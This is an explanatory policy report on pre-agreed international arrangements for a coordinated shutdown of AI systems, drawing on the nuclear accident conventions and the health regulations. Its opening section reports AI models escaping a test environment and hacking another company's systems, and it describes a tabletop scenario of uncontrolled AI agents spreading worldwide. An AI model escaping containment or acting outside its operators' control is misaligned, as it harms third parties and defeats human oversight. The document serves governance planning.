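# Emergency Agreements Made in Advance as Models for a Coordinated AI Shutdown

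## Why would states want an agreement before an AI emergency?

In a coordinated shutdown, several states halt the same AI system, or the computers it runs on, at about the same time. Governments might attempt one if a system threatened serious harm and copies of it were running in more than one country. The threat could come from people misusing the system or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily regain it. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for handling loss of control, observes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing it and very little about what to do afterwards.

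Several governments would have to agree before they acted together, and agreeing takes time, so they could agree before an emergency. A standing agreement is in force before the emergency it covers and contains triggers, which are conditions that start a duty or a procedure. An off-the-shelf agreement is a weaker variant that diplomats draft in advance but states adopt only when a crisis makes them willing.

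A single state may be unable to shut down an AI model alone. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, known as weights, and it can run on any suitable computers that hold a copy. A government can order the data centres on its own territory to switch off, but it has no such authority abroad, and a copy that keeps running there can return. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5%, so even a complete shutdown across the continent would leave about 95% running. A government therefore most needs the cooperation of the host states, meaning the states where the developer or the computers are. It could try to disable foreign machines by cyberattack or by force, but the other state might well treat that as an act of war.

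People who study AI failures use the terms "incident", "emergency" and "crisis" in overlapping ways. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that a researcher named Nguyen proposed separating them in 2025. Even definitions of "incident" differ. Some count only proven damage while others include near misses, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a report on a meeting of 36 experts in London. One workable way to separate the terms is by urgency and scale. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. It becomes an emergency when only urgent action can prevent serious harm, and a crisis when the disruption is more than ordinary institutions can manage. A coordinated shutdown is a measure for emergencies, because by the time of a crisis it may come too late.

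### The five stages

Between the moment a danger arises and the moment states stop it lie five stages. If each waits for the one before, the total delay is their sum:

total delay = detection + notification + verification + decision + action

A case from July 2026 illustrates the first three. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, models including GPT-5.6 Sol escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the case as an incident because the malfunction led directly to an attack that compromised another company's infrastructure.

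Both companies detected the July incident. Notification, between states, is a duty to tell other governments or an international body that something has happened. In July one company notified another, and it did so late. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had already identified and contained the attack when OpenAI got in touch. Verification means checking that a report is true, and the first report was incomplete. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) says that by the end of the month OpenAI had found that the escape affected more outside organisations and services than it had first disclosed.

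Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems without a shutdown by several states. Suppose copies of the models had spread to rented servers in four countries. The four governments would have to decide whether to halt particular machines, halt whole data centres or wait for more evidence. To carry out a shutdown, they would have to serve orders on the companies that run the data centres, cut power or network connections, and check that no copy had survived.

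The simple sum needs correcting when several states are involved, because they go through the later stages at the same time and the shutdown is complete only when the slowest has finished. If three governments act within an hour and the fourth takes a week, the delay is a week, and a system that can copy itself may have moved in that time.

How many hours an agreement could save depends on what it contains. It would shorten some stages of the response more than others, and it might not speed up detection. The Future Society reports that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. No diplomatic procedure can start until somebody knows there is a problem. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) write in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant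 resources before anyone detects the risk. Against such a risk, a faster decision helps only if detection is fast as well.

### What happened when officials rehearsed it

Some evidence about the decision stage comes from tabletop exercises, in which officials and experts talk through an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario named "Robot Insurgency", which the research institute RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. A total of 50 players took the parts of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of these players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts.

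In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were arriving from around the world. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents under nobody's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun to take over factories.

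In all four runs, players said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They also thought it would be difficult to set up in the time the scenario allowed, and wanted a back channel to Beijing in place beforehand. They judged the US government's ability to shut down the affected machines to be poor, and noted that many of the robots might be imported, in which case Washington would also need arrangements with foreign companies. A future treaty that requires governments to shut something down would achieve little if they do not know how to do it.

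Participants formed these opinions in two hours, and all of them played the American side. The exercise therefore shows that informed Americans expect coordination to be slow, but it does not show how long the United States and China would need.

European officials came to a similar view in exercises about AI misuse rather than loss of control. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. International negotiations proved too slow, and the players asked for multilateral arrangements that could start quickly. They also had no agreed threshold for calling the situation a national crisis, and spent time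 debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

### Why negotiating during the emergency is slow

The first reason is that the facts may be in dispute during an emergency. In the American exercise, the right response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves against Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, and until they knew who had attacked, they did not know whether China was an enemy or a partner.

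States can agree beforehand who will examine the evidence, what data a developer must hand over and how certain the examiners have to be, but they cannot settle what the examiners will find or make everyone believe it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, lists disputed origins and politicised expertise among the reasons governments improvised separately during COVID-19.

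States would also have to agree on who pays for a shutdown. It would fall hardest on the host states, whose companies would lose revenue and whose hospitals or banks might depend on the same machines, while every country would share the benefit. The European players faced a version of this problem. Their governments had publicly backed and funded the developer of the dangerous model, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. A formula for sharing costs is probably easier to negotiate before an emergency, when nobody knows whose data centres a shutdown will hit. That advantage is limited in AI because the computers are so concentrated that the likely losers can already guess who they are. Even with a formula, states could not set the amounts until the emergency happened.

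Domestic authorisation is easier because each state can arrange it in advance without a treaty. Without it, a government that wants to help may lack the legal power to switch off a private company's computers, and a parliament may need weeks to grant it. China has taken a step in that direction. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Listing these incidents still falls short of creating a tested power to halt a data centre. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to go further and create crisis powers with defined trigger conditions, subject to democratic accountability.

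States also fear that others will not follow. Advanced AI has commercial and military value, and a state that halts its machines while a rival's keep running falls behind. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the United States and China as putting national advantage ahead of cooperation, and think that China cannot at present accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Similarly, the American players asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting the emergency while the United States was busy with it. An agreement could reduce this fear by setting a common time for the shutdown and a way for each side to check on the others. Some fear would remain, because every government would still choose on the day whether to keep its word.

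Wilkinson and colleagues recommend an off-the-shelf agreement, drafted in advance, because leaders in a crisis have little time and should not negotiate from scratch. Diplomats would settle the scope, main obligations and wording early. Complex questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty could wait until states approve the text. This makes drafting much easier, but the postponed questions concern money and mistrust, so the slowest part of the bargaining would still take place during the emergency. The paper's example is an amendment phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, which was fully drafted years before states were ready to agree on it in 2016. A loss of control over AI might leave states only days or hours. They could avoid that bargaining during the emergency only if a standing agreement had already dealt with costs and enforcement.

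### What states could do today

Without an agreement, a minister or head of government would probably begin by calling a counterpart, explaining the danger and asking for particular machines to be shut down. Such a call takes minutes, but the other government may refuse, ask for proof or not answer, and with four host states the caller needs four separate conversations. Allies might manage this well, but a rival could see the request as a trick to slow it down.

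Technical experts can sometimes stop a cross-border incident without diplomacy. When the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals, an independent researcher stopped it by the evening by buying a domain name, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. That case and Hugging Face's containment of the July 2026 attack suggest that not every cross-border AI incident needs a treaty. But WannaCry had a simple fix that one person could apply from anywhere, and there may be no such fix for a copy of an AI system on computers whose owner or government refuses to turn them off.

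The formal route is a resolution of the United Nations Security Council, which can bind all member states once the Council has found a threat to international peace. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could therefore each block an order to halt computers on their own soil. When the permanent members agree, the Council can act very quickly. It demanded Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the day of the invasion, but Iraqi troops left only after a military coalition drove them out almost seven months later.

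Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, thinks it would be dangerous for countries or companies to react separately to an AI emergency. Truby's op-ed *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, summarised by the university's Centre for International Law, calls for a UN-backed framework with crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that most existing efforts to govern AI go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint.

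States have no advance agreement for an AI emergency, but their agreements in three other fields can serve as models. In 1986, within months of the Chernobyl disaster, states concluded two conventions on nuclear accidents. One obliges a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation may cross its borders, and the other provides a way to request help. The International Health Regulations oblige states to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization, and to report a few diseases, such as smallpox, from the first case. The North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, lets any member that believes its security is under threat call for consultation, in which the members discuss the threat but have no duty to act afterwards.

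## What do the 1986 nuclear accident conventions require, and have states complied?

The Soviet Union failed to warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident, and states wrote the two nuclear accident conventions in response. A reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at around 1:25 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Later that morning the plant's director signed a report to Communist Party superiors in Kiev and Moscow that greatly understated the radiation, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute. That report cannot explain the whole silence, because by the afternoon of 27 April the Soviet authorities knew enough to evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the plant, and they still told no other government.

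Sweden discovered the accident without help from Moscow. At 07:30 on Monday 28 April, an employee's shoes set off a radiation detector at the Forsmark nuclear power plant, about 150 kilometres north of Stockholm. According to the Kyiv Post, the managers could not find the source and sent some 800 people away from the site while officials measured radiation in the surrounding area. High readings soon came in from other parts of Sweden and from Finland. The Swedes ruled out Forsmark as the source at about 15:30, according to *Accident and immediate consequences*, a chronology from the anti-nuclear information service WISE. It had taken them eight hours to detect the fallout and work out that it came from somewhere to the east. At 20:00, about 67 hours after the explosion, Radio Moscow broadcast a short statement about an accident with casualties.

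States then acted quickly. On 21 May the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation for nuclear energy, asked for drafts of the two conventions. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September. The Early Notification Convention needed only three states to consent to be bound, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day by signing without a later ratification. It entered into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion. The Assistance Convention followed on 26 February 1987, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a history in the IAEA's bulletin.

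The low threshold allowed the notification convention to take effect early, but it bound only the states that had joined. According to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, the Soviet Union ratified it on 23 December 1986 and the United States on 19 September 1988. A state that had not yet joined could declare that it would apply the convention provisionally, as West Germany, the United Kingdom and the Ukrainian Soviet republic did from the day they signed. The convention's light duties make it easy to join, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) now counts 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

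### What the drafters already had

Experts from 62 countries wrote the two treaties in four weeks, with earlier work to draw on. The Board had told them to take account of two sets of guidelines that the IAEA had published before the accident. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984) dealt with help from abroad. *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985) dealt with warnings between neighbouring states.

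Comparing the 1985 guidelines with the Early Notification Convention shows how much the drafters kept and what they left out:

| Subject | 1985 guidelines | 1986 convention |
|---|---|---|
| General trigger | An actual or possible release that has crossed or might cross a border and could matter for radiation safety | Nearly the same wording |
| Practical threshold | Notify once the plant's emergency plan has led it to alert outside authorities, if its emergency planning zone reaches across the border | None |
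| Information owed | Seven items | Eight items, most of them the same |
| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Tests of communication channels | Frequent | No duty |
| Joint emergency planning | A full chapter | No duty, though states may make further arrangements |

The Assistance Convention draws at least as heavily on the 1984 guidelines that preceded it. The guidelines already covered who directs the help, who pays, who is liable for damage, what immunities foreign teams have and how the help ends, and the convention covers them all. The texts are similar enough that the guidelines must have saved time in 1986, though nobody can measure how much.

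The guidelines did not settle the main political dispute, over whether states would have to report accidents with nuclear weapons. India, Iran and others wanted the notification convention to cover every source of radiation. India's expert argued that if weapons were as safe as their owners maintained, those owners would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object. The American expert replied that weapons accidents were not a large enough hazard to justify detailed obligations, and also cited national security. Until the day before the final session, the American delegation had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. The chairman's compromise was a single sentence that allows but does not require states to report other accidents. Because most of the text was ready in advance, the experts could spend their four weeks on this dispute.

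States also dropped some of the guidelines' most practical advice, including several parts that would have made a warning quicker or more useful, and kept the parts that required little of them. Argentina's expert complained that the convention did not reflect the guidelines' recommendations on reportable events and joint planning. The experts had also removed an article under which affected states would have sent the IAEA their own contamination measurements, so that others could track the cloud. Iran proposed mentioning advance emergency planning, arguing that a warning helps only those who have already made plans, but withdrew the proposal when the American expert objected.

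Before Chernobyl, governments had shown little interest in turning the guidelines into treaties. Yet 44 of 56 countries had told the IAEA in 1982 that they might not be able to cope alone with a major radiation accident, according to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 1985). The four Nordic countries had signed a mutual assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, and the agency circulated model agreements in 1967, but by 1986 no other group of states had concluded such an agreement with it. *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia* (1986), by the IAEA officials Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh, attributes this partly to a common attitude that guidance was good to have and easy to find but would probably never be needed. Some European neighbours did sign bilateral agreements from 1977 onwards.

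The 1984 guidelines were also meant to serve as an off-the-shelf agreement that a country in trouble and a country willing to help could adopt during the emergency itself. In 1986 they instead served as drafts that helped states conclude treaties within months, too late for the accident that had prompted them but in time for the next one. A government relying on a similar draft for AI would have to assume that the first serious emergency will leave it time to prepare for a second.

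### The Early Notification Convention

The Centre for International Law's copy of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* runs to seventeen articles, of which the first seven contain nearly everything that matters in an emergency. Article 1 sets the trigger. A state has a duty to notify when an accident meets all of these conditions:

- It involves a facility or activity of that state, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction, of a kind that the article lists. The list includes any nuclear reactor wherever located, fuel plants, waste sites, transport, and radioactive materials in medicine and industry.
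- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The material has crossed an international border or may do so.
- The release could be significant for radiation safety in another state.

This is a pre-harm trigger that can apply before anyone has been hurt or any radiation has escaped. A reactor that is losing its cooling may already meet it. But the article sets no numerical threshold, such as a dose or a concentration in the air, for when a release becomes significant. Switzerland's expert warned in Vienna that countries would interpret the phrase very differently, as European governments had just done with the international radiation limits after Chernobyl. The expert wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define the phrase concretely.

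The state where the accident happens judges whether the conditions are met, since the convention gives that task to nobody else. Italy's expert objected to this because the draft let a government wait until it had concluded that the accident would affect other states. In Italy's view, early warning meant that a government had to notify unless it was clear that other states would not be affected. Italy maintained its objection when it ratified in 1990 and declared that states should report every accident, including those with purely domestic effects. Saudi Arabia had made a similar declaration in 1989.

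Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a different trigger, under which a state would have had to notify others once an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Outsiders can observe an evacuation more easily than they can judge what a government believes about a radioactive cloud. Under this rule, the evacuation of Pripyat on 27 April would clearly have obliged Moscow to warn others, a day before the alarm at Forsmark. But a secretive government could have avoided the duty by leaving its people where they were. Some delegations opposed the proposal, arguing that it went beyond what the IAEA's Board had asked for.

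Once the trigger applies, Article 2 requires the state to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and the countries that are or may be affected. It may notify those countries directly or through the IAEA. The notice covers the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place. The convention sets no deadline in hours, so it is hard to prove that a notice was late except in an extreme case. Under Article 4, the IAEA must pass the notice on at once to its members and to any other country at risk.

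Under Article 3, the compromise on weapons, states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover. All five nuclear powers of the time announced that they would do so voluntarily. The United Kingdom repeated the promise when it ratified the convention, saying that it would in practice report accidents at military facilities outside Article 1. India called the convention defective for treating nuclear-weapon states differently, and ratified it only in view of these assurances. The compulsory part of the convention does cover military reactors, including those on submarines, because it applies to reactors "wherever located". Switzerland's expert welcomed this as the first multilateral coverage of military nuclear facilities.

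After the first notice the state owes more detailed information under Article 5, including:

- the facility involved and the presumed cause
- the quantity, composition and height of the release
- the weather and water conditions needed to forecast its path
- the results of environmental measurements
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site

The notifying state has to send only the information it has at the time, but it must send more as the emergency develops. This is sensible, because a government that waited for complete data would warn its neighbours too late. The notifying state can also mark information as confidential. France's expert went further, stating that governments implicitly kept the right to withhold anything that might endanger national security. Article 6 also requires the notifying state to answer an affected state's questions promptly, though only "as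 far as is reasonably practicable".

Article 7 requires every party to name a contact point that is available continuously, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date. This is probably the convention's most useful provision, because officials can make this arrangement years before an accident and it saves the hours a foreign ministry might otherwise spend finding the right person.

A country that believes another has broken the convention has few remedies. The parties must first consult each other, and if that does not settle the dispute within a year, either may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. Article 11 allows states to opt out of this procedure when they join. China, France, Russia and the United States have done so, according to Verdragenbank.

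### The Assistance Convention

The *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* sets out rules, agreed in advance, for sending people and equipment. Sweden's expert thought such rules would prove very valuable, since time can be critical when lives are at stake. Under Article 2, any party that needs help may ask another state directly or go through the IAEA, whether or not the accident happened on its own territory. A country downwind of a damaged reactor can therefore request radiation monitoring teams for its own towns, but it cannot use the convention to send a team to the reactor unless the country that owns the reactor has asked.

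A state that receives a request must promptly decide and reply whether it can help and on what terms, but it is free to decline. To help match needs with offers faster, parties tell the IAEA in advance which experts, equipment and materials they could make available. The agency passes requests on to countries that may have what is needed, and coordinates the response if the requesting state wishes.

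The requesting state directs the operation on its own territory. The assisting state names a leader who keeps immediate control of its staff and equipment and works with the local authorities. Either side can ask to end the assistance at any time. Under these rules, the two governments don't have to negotiate command during an accident, and no foreign team can carry out measures the host government opposes.

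The convention is less strict about payment than the 1984 guidelines it grew out of, which made the requesting state pay unless the two sides agreed otherwise. Under Article 7, the assisting state may offer its help free of charge, and must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities when deciding whether to do so. If the assisting state wants its money back, the requesting state must reimburse it promptly after receiving the bill. The two governments therefore still have to agree on whether the help is free, although they can calculate the amount owed later.

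Liability was more contentious. Under Article 10, the requesting state may not sue the helpers for damage they cause on its territory, must deal with claims by others and must compensate the helpers for their own losses, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Argentina's expert considered this unfair because a country suffering an accident would also bear the cost of its rescuers' mistakes. But without this protection, few governments would send engineers into a damaged reactor abroad for fear of years of lawsuits, and their lawyers could delay departure. States may opt out of these provisions when they join, so two countries may still have to settle liability during an emergency.

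### When states gave notice

The Assistance Convention had its first test in Brazil in 1987. On 13 September, two men looking for scrap metal took apart a radiotherapy machine in an abandoned clinic in Goiânia. Its caesium-137, a glowing blue powder, spread through a scrapyard and several homes, and four people died. The authorities recognised the radiation only on 29 September, after a woman who suspected the powder was making her family ill took it to a health office. Brazil informed the IAEA within days and asked for help, and foreign doctors and radiation specialists came.

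Brazil did this although it had signed but not yet ratified the conventions. It had no duty to notify in any case, since the contamination threatened no other country. The sixteen-day delay between the theft and the discovery resulted from a failure of detection inside one city, and no notification rule could have shortened it.

Japan's response to the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011 came much closer to what the notification convention requires. An earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant's cooling systems. Japan reported the alert at the plant to the IAEA the same day, before the first reactor building exploded on 12 March and before the worst releases. Japan would have found it difficult to conceal the accident, because the world was already watching the disaster area and Japanese television showed the explosion.

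Fewer people were satisfied with the information that followed. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for faster and more detailed reports and flew to Tokyo within a week to get them. Part of the problem was that Japanese officials were themselves struggling to find out what was happening inside the reactors. But that does not explain what happened in early April, when the plant's operator deliberately released thousands of tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea and South Korea complained that Japan had not informed it beforehand.

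Ukraine had a strong incentive to report nuclear dangers during Russia's full-scale invasion, because a country under attack gains from international attention. On 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion, it told the IAEA that Russian forces had taken the Chernobyl site. On 4 March it reported within hours that fighting had started a fire at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe. Neither event caused a dangerous release, so it is doubtful whether Article 1 required notice.

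At Zaporizhzhia, verification was much slower than notification. After Russian forces captured the nuclear plant, Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for shelling it, and outsiders had no independent way to tell who was responsible. IAEA experts reached the plant on 1 September 2022, almost six months after its capture, because they first had to negotiate at length with both sides. The 1986 conventions did nothing to shorten those negotiations. Verification is much faster where the IAEA has a permanent presence. When a drone struck the protective shelter over the destroyed Chernobyl reactor in February 2025, IAEA staff stationed at the site heard the explosion, and the agency reported it the same day.

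### When nobody admitted an accident

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. No country had reported an accident. In early October, the IAEA asked governments for their measurements, and IRSN (2023), France's institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, used the replies in its own investigation. Thirty-six countries sent results, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. All of them, and nine more without monitoring equipment, denied that anything on their territory could explain the readings.

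The IAEA reported on 13 October that it could not identify any event or location as the source. Safecast, a volunteer radiation-monitoring network, noted in an analysis of the report that the report's map had hardly any data from the parts of Russia that IRSN named a month later as the most likely origin. On 20 November Russia's weather service disclosed that a station near the Mayak nuclear complex, in the southern Urals, had measured ruthenium at 986 times the usual level. The next day, Russia denied that there had been any incident at its nuclear facilities (*Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution*, 2017).

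Russia then set up an international commission that also included Sweden, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Finland and Norway. At its second meeting, in April 2018, the commission could not confirm a source (Dalton, *Commission Has Failed To Pinpoint Source Of Ru-106 Leak*, 2018). ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted the lack of a joint conclusion and stood by its own analysis of the material's origin. By 2020 researchers had concluded that the most likely source was a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses used nuclear fuel (World Nuclear News, *Very Small Quantities of Ruthenium-106 were Detected in Several European Countries*, 2020). Russia still had not reported any incident.

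Measurements outside Russia could therefore show that a release had happened and roughly where, but they could not make Russia admit it. Even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, it is unclear whether Russia broke the convention. Article 1 covers only releases that could be significant for another state, and the concentrations in other countries were far below the level at which governments would need to protect the public. But a government that knows of a large release does not know on the first day where the wind will carry it, so it can hardly be sure that its neighbours are safe. Russia has opted out of compulsory dispute settlement, so other states cannot take the question to court without its agreement.

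Two years later, on 8 August 2019, an explosion at a navy test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people. The defence ministry said a rocket engine had been involved in the accident and radiation was normal, but officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise. Two days after the explosion, Russia's state nuclear company acknowledged that the test had involved a radioactive power source. American officials later said the accident had happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea.

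Russia is not known to have notified the IAEA or its neighbours. Outsiders learned of the explosion from local reports and from sensors run by the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. Several of that organisation's radiation stations in Russia stopped transmitting data in the following days. Whether Russia was legally required to give notice depends partly on what exploded. The notification convention covers a missile's reactor, as "any nuclear reactor wherever located", but it covers a simpler power source using radioactive material only in certain civil uses and in space objects. In either case, the duty would apply only if the release also threatened another country. The voluntary promise of 1986 was meant for accidents outside these categories, and it appears to have had no effect here.

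Across these cases, governments gave notice when they wanted help, wanted attention or could not have hidden the accident. Russia stayed silent about Nyonoksa, where notice would have revealed a secret weapon, and may have done the same about an accident at Mayak. Five cases are too few to give a rate of compliance, and they probably overstate it, because the record would not include an accident that a government concealed and no foreign instrument detected. A state whose most advanced AI system had failed would often have Russia's reasons for silence, because the system could be both a military asset and a commercial secret.

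### Practising the procedures

The IAEA tests the arrangements under both conventions in exercises called ConvEx. The simplest test whether and how quickly national contact points answer, and the most demanding simulate a whole accident. In an intermediate exercise on 3 October 2023, the agency and 62 countries and international organisations rehearsed the early response to a simulated accident in Romania, according to the IAEA's *International Exercise Builds Resilience for Emergency Preparedness*.

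The largest exercises, called ConvEx-3, take place every three to five years. The IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes* (2025) describes the latest one, which lasted 36 hours on 24 and 25 June 2025 and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations. The scenario was a severe accident with a large release of radioactive material at Romania's Cernavodă power plant. Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated protective measures with Romania, and teams from seven countries, including the United States and France, measured radiation from the air and on the ground. The organisers added cyberattacks and a simulated social media network.

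Such exercises reveal outdated telephone numbers, incompatible forms and gaps in staffing, all of which cause hours of delay in a real emergency. They cannot test whether a government would report an accident it preferred to hide. Romania had volunteered to play the accident state, and the participants knew the date in advance. In a similar AI exercise, governments could practise exchanging messages, but the exercise would not show whether a government would report an AI incident it preferred to hide.

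### Which stages become shorter

Notification has improved the most. Japan in 2011 and Ukraine in 2022 informed the IAEA on the day an emergency began, whereas the Soviet Union took almost three days to announce Chernobyl. The convention is only part of the reason. Communications are also better than in 1986, and Japan and Ukraine had far more open governments than the Soviet Union. But with the contact points and the IAEA's relay, a government willing to give a warning can reach more than a hundred others without first working out whom to call.

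The notification convention does little to speed up detection, because it does not oblige states to monitor their air or to let foreign inspectors do so. The IAEA may study the need for a monitoring system at the request of a country without nuclear activities, but only if that country borders a nuclear state outside the convention. Sweden in 1986 and most of Europe in 2017 relied on instruments they already had, and on radioactive material drifting across borders and being traceable. A runaway AI system might not produce a signal that other countries could detect in this way.

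Verification becomes a little faster when the reporting state is honest, because foreign specialists can check its figures on the composition and height of a release against the weather and their own measurements. If the state withholds or falsifies figures, the conventions provide no inspectors. The decision stage is unchanged, because each government, rather than a joint body, still chooses its own protective measures.

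The Assistance Convention can shorten the action stage by settling in advance most of the terms on which foreign teams arrive. A state must first request help and another must agree to give it, and the help is only for limiting the damage. Neither convention requires a state to shut down a reactor. The Soviet Union shut down the three surviving reactors at Chernobyl within about 25 hours of the explosion and began restarting them that autumn, as states were joining the new conventions. Foreign governments that wanted the station closed had to negotiate that separately. Ukraine agreed in 1995 to close it in return for promises of Western money, and the last reactor stopped in December 2000.

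## How do the International Health Regulations raise an alarm, and what follows from it?

Like the nuclear conventions, the current International Health Regulations grew out of a government's silence about an emergency. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, until February 2003, shortly before travellers carried it to other countries. The Regulations then in force did not require China to report it, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members adopted a much broader version in 2005, which took effect on 15 June 2007.

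Unlike the nuclear conventions, the 2005 version of the regulations sets deadlines in hours. It also lets WHO act on unofficial reports and allows one official to declare an international emergency even if the affected government objects. But that official cannot order any state to respond.

### How a state decides whether to report

Health workers who notice unusual illness or deaths report them to local authorities, who pass urgent cases up to the national government. The government has 48 hours to assess each urgent report. If the event may be an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). Each country notifies WHO through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that resembles the contact points under the nuclear conventions.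 The Regulations cover health risks from any source, so if a report concerns radiation, WHO must immediately pass it to the IAEA.

To decide whether an event is notifiable, officials use a flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. The chart starts with four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A country must notify a single case of any of them at once, regardless of the context, as WHO explains in a brief on the chart. For everything else, officials answer four questions:

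- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. Officials must always apply the four questions to a second list of diseases, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. They must also apply them to any other event of possible international concern, even if nobody knows the cause. Amendments adopted in 2024 mention clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.

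The first list leaves a government almost no room for argument once a laboratory has confirmed the disease, but it works only for diseases that doctors already know. The questions can catch a new disease, but they rely on the government's judgement. Under the fourth question, the prospect of travel and trade restrictions counts as a reason to report. This is odd because that prospect is also one of the main reasons governments keep quiet.

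The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) shows how the chart works. By 16 May the country had reported eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the northeastern province of Ituri, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Ebola is on the second list, so officials have to answer the chart's questions.

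The impact was clearly serious. Besides the number of deaths, at least four health workers had died with suggestive symptoms, and no approved vaccine or drug existed for this species of the virus. Whether the event was unusual is more debatable. The DRC has had many Ebola outbreaks, but the Bundibugyo species is rare, and eight of the first 13 samples tested positive, which suggested that many more cases had gone unnoticed. The risk of international spread was high because people constantly cross the nearby borders. On 15 and 16 May, two travellers from the DRC tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital. Travel restrictions were also likely, given how other countries had reacted to Ebola in 2014.

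The answer to at least three of the questions was therefore yes, and the answers to the first and third would have been yes even before the virus reached Kampala. For countries other than the DRC, the trigger can apply before any harm has occurred, but it is not a pre-harm trigger in the full sense because people in the DRC were already dying.

The 24 hours begin when the state has assessed the event, rather than when the first patient falls ill. Even with the chart, a government can therefore delay the deadline by not testing patients or by delaying its assessment.

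### When a government does not report

Article 9 allows WHO to use sources other than a state's own notification, such as news reports, doctors' networks and other governments. WHO must then ask the state concerned whether the report is true, and under Article 10 that state has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. States must also tell WHO within 24 hours if they find evidence, such as an infected traveller, of a risk abroad that could spread. Uganda's laboratories could have exposed the outbreak in Ituri even if the DRC had tried to hide it. The nuclear notification convention has no equivalent duty.

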